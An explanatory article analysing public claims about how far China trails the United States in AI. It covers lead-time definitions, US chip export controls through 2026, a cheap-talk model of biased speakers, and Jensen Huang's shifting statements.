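# Claims about AI lead times by executives, officials and interested parties

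## What a claim about an AI lead says

Companies and countries compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and executives, government officials, investors and others close to the competition often say publicly how far ahead one side is. Most of their claims compare the United States and China, though some compare rival American companies, and the claimed leads range from almost nothing to several years.

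In November 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, said China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). A month later, he described Nvidia as "generations ahead" of China in chip technology (Fortune, 2025). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called an eternity in his world (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*).

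These claims do not all describe the same quantity, so it helps to work out what each man meant before asking who was right. Huang was talking about AI as a whole in November and about chips in December. His figure in nanoseconds, or billionths of a second, was not a measurement; he meant "very close". Schmidt spoke the year before Huang, and CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as later saying that new Chinese language models had proved him wrong about a gap of two to two and a half years.

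### Lead time

The *lead time*, or simply the lead, is how long before a rival a developer or country reached a given level of capability. For a level C:

lead at C = (date the follower reached C) − (date the leader reached C)

The follower's *lag* is the same interval as the leader's lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 defines the gap between countries in nearly the same way, as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as the other. The *frontier* is the highest level that any developer has reached at a given date.

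Calculating a lead takes two dates, the ones on which each side reaches the same level, and often only one of them has passed. A claim that China is a year behind today can mean that China has now reached the level America reached a year ago. Both dates are then in the past, and anyone with the right records can check the figure. The claim can also mean that China will reach America's current level a year from now, which is a forecast.

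The two readings can give very different numbers. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a test and gains 10 points a month, while the follower scores 40 and gains 5 points a month. The leader scored 40 six months ago, so the follower is six months behind. But the follower needs another twelve months to reach 100, so it is also twelve months behind. Both figures are valid, because the first measures the lead at level 40 and the second forecasts it at level 100. If the follower instead gained 20 points a month, it would reach 100 in three months, and the forecast would be shorter than the measurement. Until the follower reaches 100, we can only be sure that the lead at that level is at least as long as the time since the leader reached it.

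Speakers also switch units. Converting a gap in test scores into a gap in time requires an assumption about how fast scores rise. On the research group Epoch AI's index of capabilities, models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by 8 points, or about four months, since January 2026. If progress slowed to half its pace, the same 8 points would equal about eight months. Huang's unit for chips, "generations", counts product lines, which a company can release quickly or slowly.

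### The thing compared

A speaker who says "ahead in AI" may be referring to chip design, chip production, total computing power, the models companies have released, the models they have kept to themselves, or how people use all of these. The lead can be long in one area and short or negative in another.

AI chips are processors that carry out many calculations at once. This suits them both to *training* a model, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data, and to running it afterwards, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia's are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type it first built for video games. Only a few companies can manufacture these chips, and Nvidia's are made in Taiwan. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory chip that is in short supply and that some experts see as a choke point for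 China's own production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). So a Chinese company could design a chip close to Nvidia's and still be years from producing it at scale.

Huang's remarks show how easily the thing being compared can shift. He had used the word "nanoseconds" on a podcast before November 2025, and PC Gamer reported that he meant both AI technology and chipmaking. That meaning is hard to reconcile with "generations ahead" in December, though there is no conflict if he meant AI models or the skill of Chinese engineers.

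*Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. It depends on how many chips a developer can use, how fast they are and how long they run. A country's compute is hard to measure because its companies can rent chips or use chips located abroad. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent time on advanced American chips in foreign data centres even where American rules barred them from buying the same chips. Smuggled chips are also hard to count. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, senators pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China, but he gave no number, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. An estimate of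 China's compute based on Nvidia's lawful sales to China will miss both the rented and the smuggled chips.

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, that are set during training. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights so that anyone can download and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", a looser term. Chinese developers have published strong open-weight models, and by July 2026 Trump administration officials and some American AI companies wanted to shut these models out of the American market. Huang argued in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that American companies should be free to use them.

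Open weights matter to any estimate of a lead because outsiders can test the model from the day it is released. For a model that a company has trained but not released, outsiders have to rely on what the company says. A lead that counts unreleased models is an *internal lead*. It can be longer or shorter than the lead between released models, depending on which side is holding more back.

A country can also lead in adoption, meaning how widely people and businesses use AI, even if another country has a better model. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as summarized by Caixin Global (2026), puts the United States ahead in private investment and China ahead in research publications and robots. An official could honestly cite any of these as a lead in "AI".

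### The parties, the dates and the test

A country reaches a level of capability as soon as one of its companies does, so the lead between two countries compares the best company on each side, and the best company may change from one month to the next. An American company that is second or third at home can therefore have a shorter lead over its Chinese rivals than America has over China, or no lead at all. Schmidt's earlier estimate, for example, was about China as a whole, but he changed his mind because of a couple of named models from particular developers, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

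Comparing a different pair of groups changes the size of the lead, even when the measure stays the same. Epoch AI found that, on its index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, whereas the average for open-weight models behind closed ones is the four months given above. The two averages cover different periods, and neither corrects the other. Since many open-weight models are Chinese, it is easy to quote the wrong figure.

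The size of a lead also depends on the choice of dates. A developer finishes training a model, tests it, perhaps uses it in-house for a while, and then releases it, and any of these stages could count as the day the developer "reached" the new level. Outsiders usually know only the release date, so independent researchers mostly measure the *release lag*, the interval between public releases. Executives know their own company's earlier dates but seldom their rivals'. Comparing one side's internal date with the other's release date favors the side with the internal date.

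The level C can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated with some test. scaling01 uses time horizons, which grade a model by how long a human would need to do the tasks it can do. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The Stanford report compares performance scores and, according to Caixin Global, found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, while Epoch AI still measures a lag in months. Both findings can be true, because a small difference in scores may take months to make up.

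A single figure for a country's AI lead can leave out areas where that country is behind. Schmidt once told a Senate hearing that America was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10" and that the Chinese were well ahead in areas like face recognition, according to South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses 'urgency' in countering China on artificial intelligence*.

### One rivalry, several leads

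An invented case with undisputed facts shows how much these choices matter. Company A finishes a model in January and releases it in April. In July, Company B releases a model that equals A's on a programming test but falls short on a test of scientific reasoning. B matches A's model on the reasoning test only with a new version in September.

| Starting date for A | B level on programming (July) | B level on science (September) |
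|---|---|---|
| Release, in April | 3 months | 5 months |
| End of training, in January | 6 months | 8 months |

B's chief executive can say that the gap has narrowed to three months while A's says it is eight, and both are subtracting correctly. If a journalist compares the two figures, one of them will seem to be false.

The bottom row is flawed because it counts from when A finished its model to when B released one. Suppose B also holds its models back, and finished each of them two months before release. Counting from the end of training on both sides, A's lead is four months on programming (January to May) and six on science (January to July). No consistent way of counting then gives eight months, because that figure credits A for the months it kept its model private but doesn't credit B for the same. A's chief executive may still repeat the figure in good faith, since they may not know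 when B finished training.

If a third company, in the same country as A, had released an equally good model in February, A's lead over B would not change. But the lead of A's country over B's, measured between releases, would grow from three months to five on programming and from five to seven on science.

How much a spread of a few months matters depends on how one expects AI to develop. Schmidt told an audience at Harvard in November 2024 that even a lead of a few months "can get amplified" once a country has AI systems that do scientific work faster than people can, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). People who accept this contestable prediction have reason to care whether a lead is three months or eight, while either figure is small to those who think the benefits of AI will come slowly, through adoption.

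### The export rules behind the argument

Many of the best-known claims about China's lag come from disputes over *export controls*, government rules that restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US system, and a company must apply to it for a licence to ship a controlled chip to China. The bureau normally refuses applications that fall under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as an effective ban, but applicants have a real chance under case-by-case review. The rules also cover many goods made outside the United States if they contain enough American content or their makers relied on American technology.

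According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, US export controls first cut off China's access to chips, then to the tools for making them, and then to the components of those tools. The stated purpose was to keep America's lead in chips and AI while slowing China down, so the size of the lead bears directly on whether the policy is working.

The lead is a poor measure of any single rule, however. Chips that a company bought before a rule took effect keep working, and Chinese companies that expected restrictions had reason to stockpile. The bureau issued its main rules of 2022 and 2023 in a form it could enforce before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). A speaker who cites this year's lead as proof that last year's rule succeeded or failed is overlooking the delay between a rule and its effects.

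These are the decisions that the speakers were responding to:

- October 2022: The bureau imposed controls on certain advanced chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, which kept them outside the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, as the Congressional Research Service notes.
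- October 2023: The bureau closed that gap by judging chips on their total processing performance and on performance density. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. In November Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 better suited to running models than to training them.
- December 2024: New rules extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and the bureau put 140 more entities on its list of restricted buyers.
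- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could get chips freely, most other countries faced limits on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.
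- April 2025: The Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 in China.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. The text stayed on the books for another eighteen months.
- July and August 2025: The administration reversed itself on the H20 and licensed its sale, along with a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the H20.
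- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, at that time its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25% payment to the government.
- January 2026: A proclamation turned the payment into a 25% import tariff, which the government would collect when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan for a security review. A day later the bureau replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. It is debatable whether the law allows such a fee, according to Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).
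- July 2026: Members of Congress moved to write three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the American curbs as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported.
- November 2026: The bureau turned to rented chips, in a rule that it announced in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre stands. The rule also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removed most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's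 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- December 2026: Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, at a hearing on smuggled chips and export controls whose transcript Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, published. The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that the three measures needed to join the defence bill, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported. One of them would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. McGuire expected Congress to pass all three by the end of the year.

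Schmidt gave his estimate of two or three years when the 2022 and 2023 rules were in force and the H20 was still on open sale. Huang made his "nanoseconds" statement in November 2025, when Nvidia had permission to sell the H20 to China but faced a presumption of denial on the H200. The following month, the president announced that he would allow H200 sales, and in January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption with case-by-case review.

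## How a speaker's interests can shape a claim

In the invented case above, each chief executive gave the figure that suited their company. Many people who make public claims about AI leads have a similar stake. An *interested party* is a speaker who gains or loses money, office or influence depending on what listeners believe about the lead. Examples include a chip maker waiting for an export licence and an official whose policy is meant to maintain a long lead. Interested parties rarely need to lie, because the same facts usually support several honest figures.

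### Shaping a figure without a false statement

A speaker can make a lead seem larger or smaller by choosing what to compare. In June 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", said that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House later explained that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, which relayed a Reuters report. A speaker could accurately quote the first figure to alarm an audience or the second to calm it. Changing the unit can have a similar effect. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs led Chinese ones by six to nine months, and that the United States had about seven times as much compute. The second figure makes the American lead sound much larger, though both describe the same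 two countries at the same time.

Wang's range also shows how a speaker can pick the best or worst case, since "as little as six months" and "as much as nine" both describe it accurately. Test results give a speaker even more choice, because a company can cite only the one test on which it has nearly caught up.

Speakers may also adapt their claims to the audience. An executive might tell investors about the test on which the company is furthest ahead, and tell officials about the one on which a rival is closing in. Money need not be the motive. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, experts tended to recommend whatever the decision maker already preferred, even when everyone knew the experts had no bias, and the decision makers discounted the advice accordingly. An adviser may be similarly tempted to agree with a government that already wants to sell chips or ban their sale.

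Finally, a speaker can rely on knowledge that others can't check. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into two kinds. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify whatever they say, while in the other they can say anything. The first kind roughly fits claims about released models, and the second roughly fits claims about an internal lead. "You should see what we have in the lab" may be true, but a speaker could say the same thing if it were false.

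Journalists and editors then choose among the claims. Sacks said "Maybe they're 3-6 months", according to the Reuters report *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025). The headline left out "maybe" and added "only". *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) appeared in November 2026 under a headline that put the possible gap at "up to nine months", which gives the top of a range without the bottom. Two headlines aren't enough to show how common this is, but the effect doesn't require bad faith. Suppose nine insiders estimate a lead at six to eight months and a tenth says "nanoseconds". If reporters mostly quote the tenth, the public will think experts are far more divided than they are.

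### One number, opposite policies

We often can't guess a speaker's figure from what the speaker sells, because the same figure can support opposite policies.

The claim that America's lead is short can support opposite policies. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang spent years warning that China could win the AI race and that controls on advanced chips had backfired. TTNews' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* reports his view that withholding American chips only helps Chinese firms, which is an argument for resuming sales. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also described a shrinking lead in July 2026, but it asked for tighter controls. It said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised *distillation*, which means training one model on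 the outputs of another, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

A long lead can also be used to argue for or against export controls. When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he said America would keep its lead because its own customers were already moving to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with the Rubin generation to follow, and the deal covered neither, DW reported. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. On this argument, America's lead is long enough to allow the sales. But a supporter of controls can cite the same lead as evidence that the controls are working. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, described the aim of American policy since 2022 as maintaining "as large of a lead as possible". If that is the aim, no lead is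 long enough to make the restrictions unnecessary.

Sacks used the claim of a short lead in two more arguments. After giving his estimate for models, he warned that too much regulation at home could hurt American companies, according to Alper. In an interview the same month, he said China was at most two years behind in chip design, The Japan Times reported. He cited Huawei's progress as one reason for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, according to TechSpot, though he still wanted to keep the best chips out of China. Unsurprisingly, when the gap between models appeared to be narrowing in July 2026, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American policy as being at a crossroads.

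All of these arguments need a second premise, about what chip sales do to the lead. For a decision on exports, the quantity that matters is roughly:

effect of selling = (future lead if sales go ahead) − (future lead if they don't)

This formula doesn't include today's lead. If the lead is now six months, controls may have added five months, added nothing, or shortened it by pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Two people can therefore agree on the six months and disagree completely about the licence. Today's lead can still affect how much risk a government will accept, but it doesn't establish whether the effect is to lengthen or shorten the lead.

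Speakers usually stand to gain or lose money from a policy rather than from an estimate of the lead. If all we know about a company is that it wants to sell chips in China, we can predict its view of export controls with some confidence, but its estimate of China's lag with much less. This is a rule of thumb drawn from a handful of cases, and it is harder to apply when a speaker has several interests at once. An AI company may want investors to believe that its lead is large and officials to believe that the lead is in danger. Saying "we are ahead but they are catching up" serves both purposes, and it may also be true.

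### How much a biased speaker can convey

If we know which way a speaker leans, we can still learn something from what they say, and economists have worked out how much under simple assumptions. They use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send, commit nobody to anything and can't be verified. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). The version below is the easiest to calculate and comes from *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), written for students at MIT.

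A speaker knows the true state of the world, m, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A listener, who doesn't know m, hears the speaker's message and then takes an action. The listener wants the action to equal m, while the speaker wants it to equal m + b, where b is the speaker's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted. Both know everything about this setup, including b, except that only the speaker knows m.

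When the model is applied to AI, its scale from 0 to 1 can represent a lead of 0 to 24 months, and the action can be the estimate on which an official bases a decision. With b = 0.05, the speaker wants the official to act as if the lead were 1.2 months longer than it is. Even this small disagreement means the official can't trust exact figures. If the official believed every figure, the speaker would add 1.2 months to the truth. If the official subtracted 1.2 months to compensate, the speaker would add 2.4. However much the official subtracts, the speaker wants to add 1.2 months more than that.

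Vague claims do better. Suppose the speaker only says which of several ranges the lead falls in. Call the cut-points between ranges a(1), a(2) and so on, with a(0) = 0 at the bottom of the scale and 1 at the top. The official, on hearing a range, acts on its midpoint. For the speaker to report honestly, a speaker whose true state is exactly at a cut-point must be indifferent between the range below and the range above. That speaker's preferred action, a(i) + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

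a(i) + b = ½ × [ (a(i−1) + a(i))/2 + (a(i) + a(i+1))/2 ]

Rearranging gives the rule for the cut-points:

a(i+1) = 2a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b

Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 here. With three ranges, if the first has width x, then x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x is 0.133 and the cuts fall at 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges would require 4x + 1.2 = 1, which makes x negative, so this speaker can credibly distinguish at most three.

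| What the speaker conveys | True lead | Estimate the official acts on |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 0 to 3.2 months | 1.6 months |
| "Medium" | 3.2 to 11.2 months | 7.2 months |
| "Long" | 11.2 to 24 months | 17.6 months |

Suppose the true lead is three months, but the speaker wants the official to act as if it were 4.2. If the speaker truthfully says "short", the official acts on 1.6 months, which is 2.6 months lower than the speaker wants. If the speaker says "medium", the official acts on 7.2, which is 3 months too high. The speaker would like to exaggerate a little but can only exaggerate a lot, so honesty is the better choice. If this speaker announces a lead of "seven months", the official should take that to mean only "medium".

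Even so, listening helps the official a lot. Without any message, the official's best guess is 12 months, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 6.9 months. With the three messages, the error falls to 3.0 months. A speaker with a smaller bias can credibly make more precise claims. At b = 0.01, about a week on this scale, the speaker can credibly use seven ranges. At b = 0.25, which is six months, no claim is credible.

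The ranges are also narrowest at the end of the scale that the speaker would rather avoid. A speaker who wants the lead to look long is most informative when admitting that it is short. For a speaker who wants it to look short, the cuts move to 12.8 and 20.8 months, and the most precise message is that the lead is very long.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such ranges exist, but they repaired the proof, and the theorem stands. The model doesn't guarantee that people will communicate this well. It always has another equilibrium, which economists call "babbling", in which the speaker's words have no connection to the truth and the listener rightly ignores them. Both sides prefer the three-range outcome, which is the best case.

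The figures of 3.2 and 11.2 months are not real thresholds for claims about AI, because the 24-month scale and the 1.2-month bias are made up and the model leaves out several things that matter in the actual dispute.

The model has only one speaker, but in practice an official hears from chip makers, AI companies and other officials, who have different biases and can contradict one another. This can help, but Wolitzky notes that when speakers have large biases and the dispute is about a single quantity, the listener can't reliably get the whole truth out of them. With two quantities, such as the lead in chips and the lead in models, the listener can sometimes do better by relying on each speaker for the part in which that speaker has no stake. This approach can fail, however, when only some combinations of the two quantities are possible.

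A claim's credibility can also depend on how many audiences hear it. If a speaker wants investors to overestimate the lead and officials to underestimate it, the speaker has a reason to distort the claim in a private meeting with either group. A public speech that both will hear can be more credible, because a distortion that helps the speaker with one group hurts the speaker with the other.

The assumption that the official knows the speaker's bias is harder to defend. To discount a claim, the official has to know the direction of that bias, and Nvidia and Anthropic both had reasons to call the lead short while wanting opposite decisions. Knowing a speaker's stated motives may not be enough either. In experiments by Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, some people deceived their listeners even without a conflict of interest, while others seemed to dislike lying in itself.

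The model also leaves out reputation, because its speaker speaks once and never meets the listener again. An executive or official who talks about China every month can be judged on last year's figures, which is a reason to be careful, at least when someone will eventually check. Concern for reputation gives listeners little protection when the claim is about an unreleased AI model or is too vague to be proved wrong.

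### Statements against interest

A *statement against interest* is a claim that, if believed, would harm the speaker. American courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, but they can admit a statement against interest if the speaker is unavailable to testify. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, the statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. According to a report by New Jersey Courts, the committee behind the rule assumed that people don't say damaging things about themselves without good reason to think them true.

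TechSpot reported in 2025 that the founder of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, had admitted that its chips were a generation behind the best American ones. A company that sells chips doesn't normally advertise this, so the admission deserves more weight than a boast would. It suggests that the founder was sincere, but a sincere executive can still be wrong, particularly about a competitor's unreleased work.

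Such statements can also mislead, as a drug case before the US Supreme Court shows. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who confessed to transporting it and said that it belonged to a man named Williamson. O'Connor (1994), in *Williamson v. United States*, held that the damaging parts of a confession do not make the rest credible, and that courts must judge each remark separately. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," she wrote. Harris had invented part of his first account. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the principle but thought that none of the confession deserved trust. Because the police already had the drugs, a denial would hardly have helped Harris, so admitting his own part did him little further harm and let him shift the blame.

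An American AI executive who says "our lead is only a few months, so Washington must tighten controls" is making two claims. The claim about the lead may hurt the executive with investors, which makes it somewhat more credible but adds no support to the claim about controls. If public tests already show a lead of a few months, even the claim about the lead is close to Harris's position, since it admits only what everyone can see.

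It's also easy to misjudge which claims serve a speaker's interests. If an American company wants to sell to China, praise for Chinese AI from the head of the company supports its case, even though it sounds like a reluctant admission. Even the Huawei founder's remark could have helped his company, because Washington has less reason to further restrict a company that seems weak. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) describe consistent findings that people trust a speaker more when the speaker takes an unexpected position. Those findings are about how trustworthy the speaker seems, so a speaker can gain trust by making a convenient claim look like a reluctant one.

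### What insiders know

Interested parties are often the best-informed people available. A laboratory's chief executive knows what the company has trained but not released, and a chip maker knows what its customers are ordering. The cheap-talk model assumes that the speaker knows more than the listener, and in the example above, an official who ignored the biased speaker would more than double their own typical error. So a speaker's interest is a reason to discount a claim and look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

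How much an insider knows depends on the claim. A lead time is the difference between a company's own dates and its rivals' dates. Executives seldom know their rivals' internal dates, so their statements deserve the most attention when they concern their own company's dates.

In November 2026, after reports that Huang had had an affair with a woman whom American intelligence officials suspected of spying for China, The Straits Times ran a column by Catherine Thorbecke arguing that everything he had said about China no longer counted, "whether he was wrong or right". PBS News reported in December that Huang disputes that she was a Chinese agent. The column may be accurate as a description of politics, but the reports contained no evidence about how far behind Chinese models were or whether export controls had slowed them.

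In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller complained that the scandal had crowded out the question of whether the controls were wise. He thinks they are unwise because they push Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers. Yet he also attributes the leading AI laboratories' support for controls to a wish for protection from competition. That may well be one of their motives, but they could still be right about what the chips would do for China.

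## What chip makers say about China's lag

Within about ten weeks in 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, variously said that China was "nanoseconds", about six months and several generations of chips behind America. He was comparing different things, so these remarks conflict less than the headlines suggest. But his remarks about chips, the subject he knows best, do conflict.

### From "right behind us" to "nanoseconds"

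On April 30, 2025, Huang was in Washington for the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives and legislators. Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China had recently become subject to a licence. "China is right behind us," he said, according to Fortune. "We're very, very close." He singled out Huawei as a designer of AI chips and said that any new version of the AI Diffusion Rule would have to recognise how much the world had changed. This suggests he was thinking mainly of chips, but Cove, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*, reported the remark as a claim about AI in general.

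In July, Huang told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that China's technology ecosystem was "unique" and that the country's AI would keep advancing even without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs (2025). He also said he wanted to keep serving the Chinese market. His claim about China's progress would have sounded like a compliment to Chinese viewers, but in Washington it was also an argument that export controls don't work.

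Huang gave his best-known figure in a September episode of BG2, a technology and investment podcast (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Co-host Brad Gerstner said that Huawei had a three-year plan to overtake Nvidia, funded by profits from a Chinese market that Nvidia could no longer reach. He asked where Nvidia stood in China and what America should do to win the AI race.

Huang praised China's engineers, its entrepreneurs and the competition among its provinces, then rejected several claims he had heard about the country. He said the idea that it could never build AI chips "just sounded insane". To the claim that it couldn't manufacture, he replied that manufacturing was the one thing it could certainly do. He also dismissed the idea that China was years behind: "Is it two years? Three years. Come on. They're nanoseconds behind us." He concluded that "we've got to go compete".

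In that answer, "nanoseconds" most likely referred to chip-making. Gerstner had asked about Huawei and Nvidia, Huang had just been talking about chips and factories, and Nvidia would be competing to sell chips. We can't be certain, because Gerstner had also mentioned the AI race and Huang had been describing Chinese industry in general.

In November Huang explicitly applied the word to the whole field of AI. He had probably first used it about chips, to mock estimates of two or three years.

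### Six months on models, generations on chips

Huang gave a much more careful answer on December 3, 2025, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. When his host, John Hamre, asked whether America was losing to China, Huang joked that "it was a very good headline" and said it had left out his disclaimer. According to the transcript, CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he then divided AI into five layers and compared the two countries on each.

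| Layer | Who Huang thought was ahead | What he said in support |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | China | It has twice as much energy as the United States, and its supply is growing while America's is flat |
| Chips | United States, by "generations" | Everybody recognises it |
| Infrastructure | China, in speed of building | An American data centre takes about three years to build, while China "can build a hospital in a weekend" |
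| Models | United States, by about six months at the frontier; China, by a wide margin in open source | Most of the world's 1.4 million models are open source |
| Applications | No clear verdict, but he warned America not to fall behind | About 80% of Chinese people would say AI will do more good than harm, and Americans would say the reverse |

Some of this evidence is weak, because hospitals differ from data centres and people who are optimistic about AI don't necessarily use it more. Huang gave a lead in months only for frontier models, and he hedged it twice: "We are probably, call it, six months ahead." He didn't say which models he was comparing or by what test.

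Huang argued that start-ups, universities and scientists all depend on being able to download and change software, so a country that is behind in open source will have trouble spreading AI through its economy. Nvidia has its own reason to favor open models, since anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it. Huang's claim could still be correct, but it is about open models rather than the frontier, so subtracting China's lead in open source from America's six-month lead at the frontier would be a mistake.

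The figure for chips is harder to reconcile with what Huang had said in September. He told Hamre that America was "several generations ahead", and later that Nvidia now brings out a new generation every year. If the best Chinese chip today matches Nvidia's from three generations ago, China is three years behind, or more if the older generations came more than a year apart. "Several generations" therefore means a lag of roughly the two or three years that he had laughed at on the podcast.

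If "nanoseconds" referred to chips, the two statements can't both be literally true. Huang may have meant that China would catch up fast. At CSIS he said China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's was growing by 20 to 30%, and that at those rates it "doesn't take long to catch up".

If China's chip industry is one-tenth the size of its competitors' and doubles every year while theirs grows by 25%, its relative size increases by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 each year, and the two sides are equal after about five years. The starting ratio is invented, and few industries keep doubling for that long. The calculation also concerns the industry's size, while "generations" describes how advanced its best chips are, and a country can make enormous numbers of chips that are three generations old.

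Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei admitted in 2025 that the company's chips were behind and put the gap at one generation, while Huang put it at several. Each man's estimate favors his own company's products. At one generation a year, Ren's gap would be about 12 months, the low end of the White House's summer 2025 estimate of one to two years.

They may also have been measuring different things. Huang told the CSIS audience that a GPU for an AI data centre is a machine that weighs two tons, has 1.5 million parts and costs $3 million. The gap between two companies' individual chips can grow or shrink once each company builds them into a complete system. A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That takes more electricity, but Huang had just said that China had plenty.

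### What Nvidia stands to gain

On the BG2 podcast, Huang said that Nvidia had once held 95% of the Chinese market. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reports that by October 2025 he was saying its share had fallen to zero and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea. In May he had warned of a "tremendous loss" if American companies were shut out of a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*).

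If buyers spent the whole $50 billion on chips, which is an upper limit, Nvidia's old share would bring in $47.5 billion. A fifth of the market would bring in $10 billion, and a quarter of that would go to the government under the terms that President Trump announced for the H200. Huang said on the podcast that he had told investors to assume no sales to China, so either amount would be a pleasant surprise to them. He also said that anyone who thought the Chinese market unimportant had "their head deep in the sand".

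However, an American licence wouldn't be enough to win the market back. Gerstner pointed out that after Washington allowed sales of the H20, China seemed to be turning Nvidia away. Huang joked at CSIS that his might be the first company in history "banned on both sides". The fall he describes, from 95% of the market to zero, therefore reflects Chinese policy as well as American export controls.

Fortune (2025) reported that on the day of his CSIS talk, Huang met President Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, while technology executives were lobbying for limited chip sales to China, among other things. Later that month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Both of Huang's points about chips, the long American lead and China's fast growth, supported the case for allowing those sales.

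Claiming a long lead also helps chip makers sell chips, since data centre companies want the supplier that is generations ahead. Huang's remark at CSIS that America was several generations ahead "but don't be complacent" therefore suited customers as well as officials.

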